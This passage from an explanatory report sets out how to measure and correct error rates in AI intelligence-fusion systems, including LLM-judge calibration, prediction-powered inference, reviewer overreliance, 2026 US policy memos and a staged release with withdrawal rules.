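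The formula *n* ÷ (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)) roughly estimates how many independent trials *n* partly dependent reports are worth. If the correlation between errors, *ρ*, is only 0.01, 1,000 reports from one crisis are worth about 91 independent trials, and no number of reports from it would be worth more than 100. Thirty crises with 1,000 reports each and no errors would then show that the error rate is below about 1 in 900. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 330 such crises. An evaluator also can't estimate the correlation from a run with no errors.

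If the summaries contain errors, the evaluator can calculate a margin of error for the error rate by resampling whole crises. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, uses the same technique because reviews of one paper are related. Each of its 10,000 resamples drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the comparisons from each paper together, and the variation between resamples gave the margin. The method works badly with only three or four crises, and not at all when none of them contains an error, because every resample then has an error rate of zero.

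In that case, counting crises is more honest than counting reports. If the system invented no attacks in sixty independent crises, that would show that it invents one in at most 5% of crises. Most of those sixty would have to be synthetic, and they would need different places, feeds and kinds of event to count as separate trials.

### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

Few organisations can pay people to grade 30,000 entries, so software will do most of the grading. If its error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of wrong events that the checker catches, *f* the share of good events that it wrongly flags, and *θ* the true error rate:

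Share flagged = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

*θ* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to LLM judges. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong events, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6% of everything. The true error rate is (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%. For every 1,000 events:

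| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong events | 10.7 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Good events | 49.3 | 937.3 | 986.7 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Only about 18% of the checker's flags are real errors, so treating its 6% figure as the true error rate would make the system seem more than four times worse than it is.

The correction depends heavily on *f*. If people label 100 good events and the checker wrongly flags five, its real rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. The true error rate in the example could then be anywhere from zero to about 5.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, as they are for a weak checker. If they are equal, the checker does no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero.

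*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that reported no errors in a batch of conversations with software that handles transactions, although its recall was only about 0.2. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also labelled some of the data. If human labels show that a checker catches 80% of invented events, and none of its flags among 30,000 entries turns out to be correct, the highest plausible rate of invented events is 3 ÷ (0.8 × 30,000), or 1 in 8,000. If the checker catches only 20%, the highest plausible rate is 1 in 2,000. If it wrongly flags 5% of entries, people would have to examine about 1,500 flags to learn that none was correct.

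The correction also needs recall measured on the same unit as the rate being corrected. The recall of 0.2 was for patterns of error, but the correction needs a figure for single turns in a conversation, so the paper presents its corrected rates as illustrations. Someone estimating the share of wrong events in a fusion system should likewise test the checker on events rather than sentences.

The checker's error rates must also be the same in the labelled sample as in the rest of the data. In the study of scientific reviews, GPT-5.4 decided whether two review comments were similar. The researchers measured its mistakes on 164 pairs and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs of human comments, which the sample did not. The researchers call their assumption that the error rates were the same in both sets plausible but untested. A checker calibrated on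 peacetime news could easily do worse in a crisis, when more reports are hedged or contradict one another.

### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of grading. It doesn't need separate figures for *s* and *f*. People label a random sample of the entries, the checker grades all of them, and the difference between the two on the sample corrects the checker's overall average:

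Estimate = checker's rate on all entries + (human rate − checker's rate on the sample)

Suppose the checker flags 6% of 20,000 events. People label 500 other events, chosen at random from the same accounts, and find seven wrong, or 1.4%. The checker flags 31 of those 500, or 6.2%, including six of the seven. The estimated error rate is 6% + (1.4% − 6.2%), which is 1.2%.

That looks like a good use of the checker, but it is actually less precise than ignoring it.

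| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.4% | ±1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2% | ±2.0 points |
| The improved version, PPI++ | 1.4% | ±0.9 points |

The margins are rough because the sample contains only seven errors. The basic method does badly because the checker's 25 false flags add more random variation than its six correct flags remove. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPI++ fixes this by multiplying the checker's verdicts by a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Even with the best weight, which is about 0.19 here, 20,000 automatic verdicts improve precision only as much as about 90 extra human labels would.

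Prediction-powered inference is much more useful when errors are common. If a quarter of claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, 500 human labels plus 20,000 automatic ones give an estimate about as precise as 1,600 human labels would. The method therefore suits claim-level scores better than invented attacks, which are rare. For invented attacks, people should examine every flag and a random sample of what the checker passed.

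Cowen-Breen and colleagues extend the method to several checkers with different prices. Their software calculates how often to use each one, using mostly cheap checkers when the budget is small and adding better ones as the budget grows. Whatever the mix, people must label a random sample of entries. If they label only entries that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong.

### Testing the analyst and the system together

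In most organisations an analyst will read the system's account before a commander does, so the errors that matter most are those left after review. Overreliance, which means accepting a system's output without the checking it needs, can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors when they open the cited source and 10% when they don't. A new version that makes fewer errors could still leave as many after review if reviewers opened the source less often.

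| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 statements | 40 | 20 |
| Share of statements whose source reviewers open | 60% | 10% |
| Share of errors they catch | 58% | 18% |
| Errors left after review | 16.8 | 16.4 |

The newer system makes half as many errors, but its users check so much less that the commander sees almost the same number.

Nobody knows how realistic these figures are for intelligence work. Palmieri and colleagues finished a survey in July 2026 in which none of the studies of agentic systems had tested whether human oversight worked. They describe one small experiment, with ten participants, in which professional threat hunters were as likely to accept fake threat reports as real ones, and accepted most of the fakes. The fakes were meant to deceive, so the experiment doesn't measure how often analysts miss ordinary mistakes. In another study, security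 professionals rated their experience with threat intelligence at a median of 4 out of 5 but their familiarity with language models at only 2.

Guan's timing study measured how fast people checked a claim when that was their task, so it doesn't show whether a busy duty officer would check one at all. An evaluator can find out by running an exercise with planted errors and recording which citations each reviewer opens before approving the account. Giving some reviewers ten minutes and others an hour would show how much time pressure affects their checking. The planted errors should be rare, because people who expect an error on every page will check more carefully than they would at work.

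The exercise also needs a group of analysts who work without the system. Analysts made fusion errors long before language models existed, as in the Curveball case. No team of analysts has shown an error rate below 1 in 10,000 either, so it would be unfair to require that rate only of software. A stricter standard for software is still justified, because commands that use the same model can all make the same mistake on the same night, which is less likely with separate teams of analysts.

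Such comparisons need many scenarios. Suppose analysts make a serious error in 20% of scenarios without the system and 10% with it. An evaluator would need about 200 independent scenarios in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The evaluator would need fewer if each analyst worked on some scenarios with the system and others without it, because differences in skill between analysts would matter less.

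An account with fewer errors may not lead to better decisions. Palmieri and colleagues found no paper that measured whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence were faster, more accurate or better calibrated. An exercise could end with a decision, such as whether to board a ship, photograph it or wait. The evaluator could then use the answer key to score the harm each choice would have done. If commanders ask for a photograph whichever account they read, the better account didn't change their decision in that scenario. It might still have helped them decide an hour sooner, so the exercise should also record when each decision is made.

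### Official requirements in late 2026

American rules now ask for both rapid adoption and rigorous testing, but the public ones don't say how many errors are too many.

The January 2026 strategy memo makes the clearest case for speed. In it the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, orders its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Officials must remove obstacles in several areas, including "test and evaluation and certification", and a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must also track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The memo calls for benchmarks of "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, but not for any measure of faithfulness.

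The Pentagon's responsible AI principles remain in force. According to Schuler, they require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and hold personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement. A fusion system that can't link a statement to its source would have trouble meeting the traceability requirement. But the January memo requires the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, so it is unclear how closely the Pentagon will follow the principles when they slow a project down.

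The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, goes further on testing. It requires "rigorous" measures that include testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A policy for governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September. Standard test methods were due by 3 October, but they go to White House officials for review and may remain classified. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Its public text defines "AI incident response" but doesn't assign it to anyone.

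Observers disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes policy more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes its replacement of the Biden administration's NSM-25 as a shift from governance first to speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance than the Trump administration took at first. Both can be right, since they compare the memorandum with different starting points. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess it separately. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring systems to be tested before use, monitored while they run and easy to cut off. Horowitz finds more continuity with NSM-25 than change, and doubts whether the administration will carry out the accountability provisions.

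Intelligence analysts also have Directive 203, whose rules on sources, likelihood and confidence date from 2015, before language models could draft a report. An analyst could use it to judge a finished account, but it doesn't cover how to test the software that wrote the account. This is consistent with CNN's finding that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, although the new test methods could eventually provide one.

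The ship report led three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, to demand an investigation, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship case, the Minab strike and any similar failures that the public had not heard about. They also criticised the end of NSM-25 and argued that tradecraft standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors. No test could prove that a system meets that standard, because even when a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate that is above zero. The standard makes more sense as a rule for reviewers, who can refuse to release a statement until someone has read its source.

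*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes the Fudan University scholar Shen Yi on the danger of putting speed before verification. The newspaper has an obvious interest in criticising the US military, but the senators made much the same point.

### Whether to bar, restrict or deploy them

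One option is to keep these systems out of crisis warning altogether, because nobody has publicly shown that one has a low enough error rate, nobody has measured how they affect decisions, and a mistake could start a war. But it is hard to decide what to ban, since a ban on fusion systems wouldn't have prevented the ship report unless it also covered general-purpose chatbots. A ban would also leave analysts with more reports than they can read, and analysts also miss warnings and merge separate events.

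A more limited rule would let the software point analysts to reports but not write the account. Palmieri and colleagues recommend something close to this, in which AI collects and sorts material and analysts verify it and write the reports. Some evidence supports this division. One study in their survey tested seven chatbots on tweets about cybersecurity. GPT-4 recognised relevant tweets with an F1 of 0.94, but the chatbots were about 25% worse than specialised software at picking out names and technical details. In the test built on real threat analysts' work, models sorted 488 articles adequately but did worse at searching further and drafting. All of these models are old, so the gap between sorting and writing may have narrowed.

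Pointing the analyst to reports doesn't remove every risk. If the software ranks the ministry's denial 400th, she will probably never see it, and her own account will omit it. Pointing also saves less time than a finished draft would.

The case for deploying the systems with checks is that waiting can also do harm. According to the January memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it gives no figures. Whether that is true depends on what people do with the output. Suppose a system would provide two useful warnings a month that analysts would otherwise miss, and one false alarm that someone acts on. A three-month delay then loses six warnings and avoids three false alarms. Counting the less harmful kind of error as one unit of harm, the delay does 54 units and prevents 3 if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, but does 6 and prevents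 27 if a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss.

The argument about delay is therefore strong for sending ambulances but weak for boarding ships. It supports approving one use at a time, starting with pointing, rather than making a single decision to deploy or wait. Analysts can carry on as before during much of the testing, which reduces the harm from delay.

### Releasing a system in stages

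A staged release could look like this:

| Stage | What the system may do | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Process synthetic feeds and replays | An upper limit for each serious type of error |
| Trial running | Write accounts of live feeds that only evaluators read | Results at least as good as analysts' accounts of the same days |
| Pointing | Show analysts reports that may matter | Few serious omissions, and analysts who open the sources |
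| Drafting | Write cited drafts for analysts to approve | Fewer serious errors after review than analysts make alone |
| Alerts | Send unconfirmed alerts that can justify reversible actions | No further stage; a person checks the original sources before any use of force |

During a trial, analysts should finish their own accounts before seeing the system's, or the comparison will be worthless. Comparing the two sets also gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose analysts find 80 real events in a month and the system finds 70, with 60 in both lists. If they find events independently, the total is about 80 × 70 ÷ 60, or 93. Together they found 90, so both missed about three. The real number missed is probably higher, because obscure events are hard for both to find.

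A trial run may last six months without a crisis. Such a trial is a good test of false alarms on quiet days, since real feeds are messier than synthetic ones. It won't show how the system handles twenty similar strikes in one night, so the synthetic tests have to cover that.

Each new model partly invalidates the earlier results. At 1,000 candidate events a day, 30,000 trials take 30 days, so under the Pentagon's schedule a newer model could be due on the day a test ends. Repeating the full test for every model is impractical, but a developer can run the old and new versions on the same private test cases and compare the results. If the new version corrects 30 of 2,000 cases and gets wrong 12 that the old one got right, its average improves by 0.9 percentage points, but somebody should still read the 12 new errors. An invented attack among them would be a reason to keep the old version. For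 major changes, a full test can follow.

The developer also has to label a new sample to test the checker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing old measurements of a checker assumes it makes the same mistakes on the new model's output. A new prompt, feed or translation program can alter the results as much as a new model can. Vendors sometimes update models without warning. NSPM-11 could help because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

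The organisation should write down its conditions for withdrawal before release, before anyone has a reason to defend the system. If an invented attack is reported to a commander, the organisation should suspend alerts until someone has traced the cause. Other serious errors need a numerical limit. Suppose testing found a serious error in 1% of accounts, and the rule is to suspend drafting if a batch of 100 contains four or more. If the rate is still 1%, a batch has about a 2% chance of triggering the rule. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance is about 74%. Reviewers must check a random sample of accounts as well as complaints, because complaints miss the errors that nobody notices.

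Withdrawing the system is realistic only if analysts can take over. A team that has stopped reading the feeds, or has lost half its staff since the system arrived, may keep using a faulty system in a crisis because it has no other way to follow the feeds. Regular days without the system would keep the analysts in practice and show how long the work takes them.
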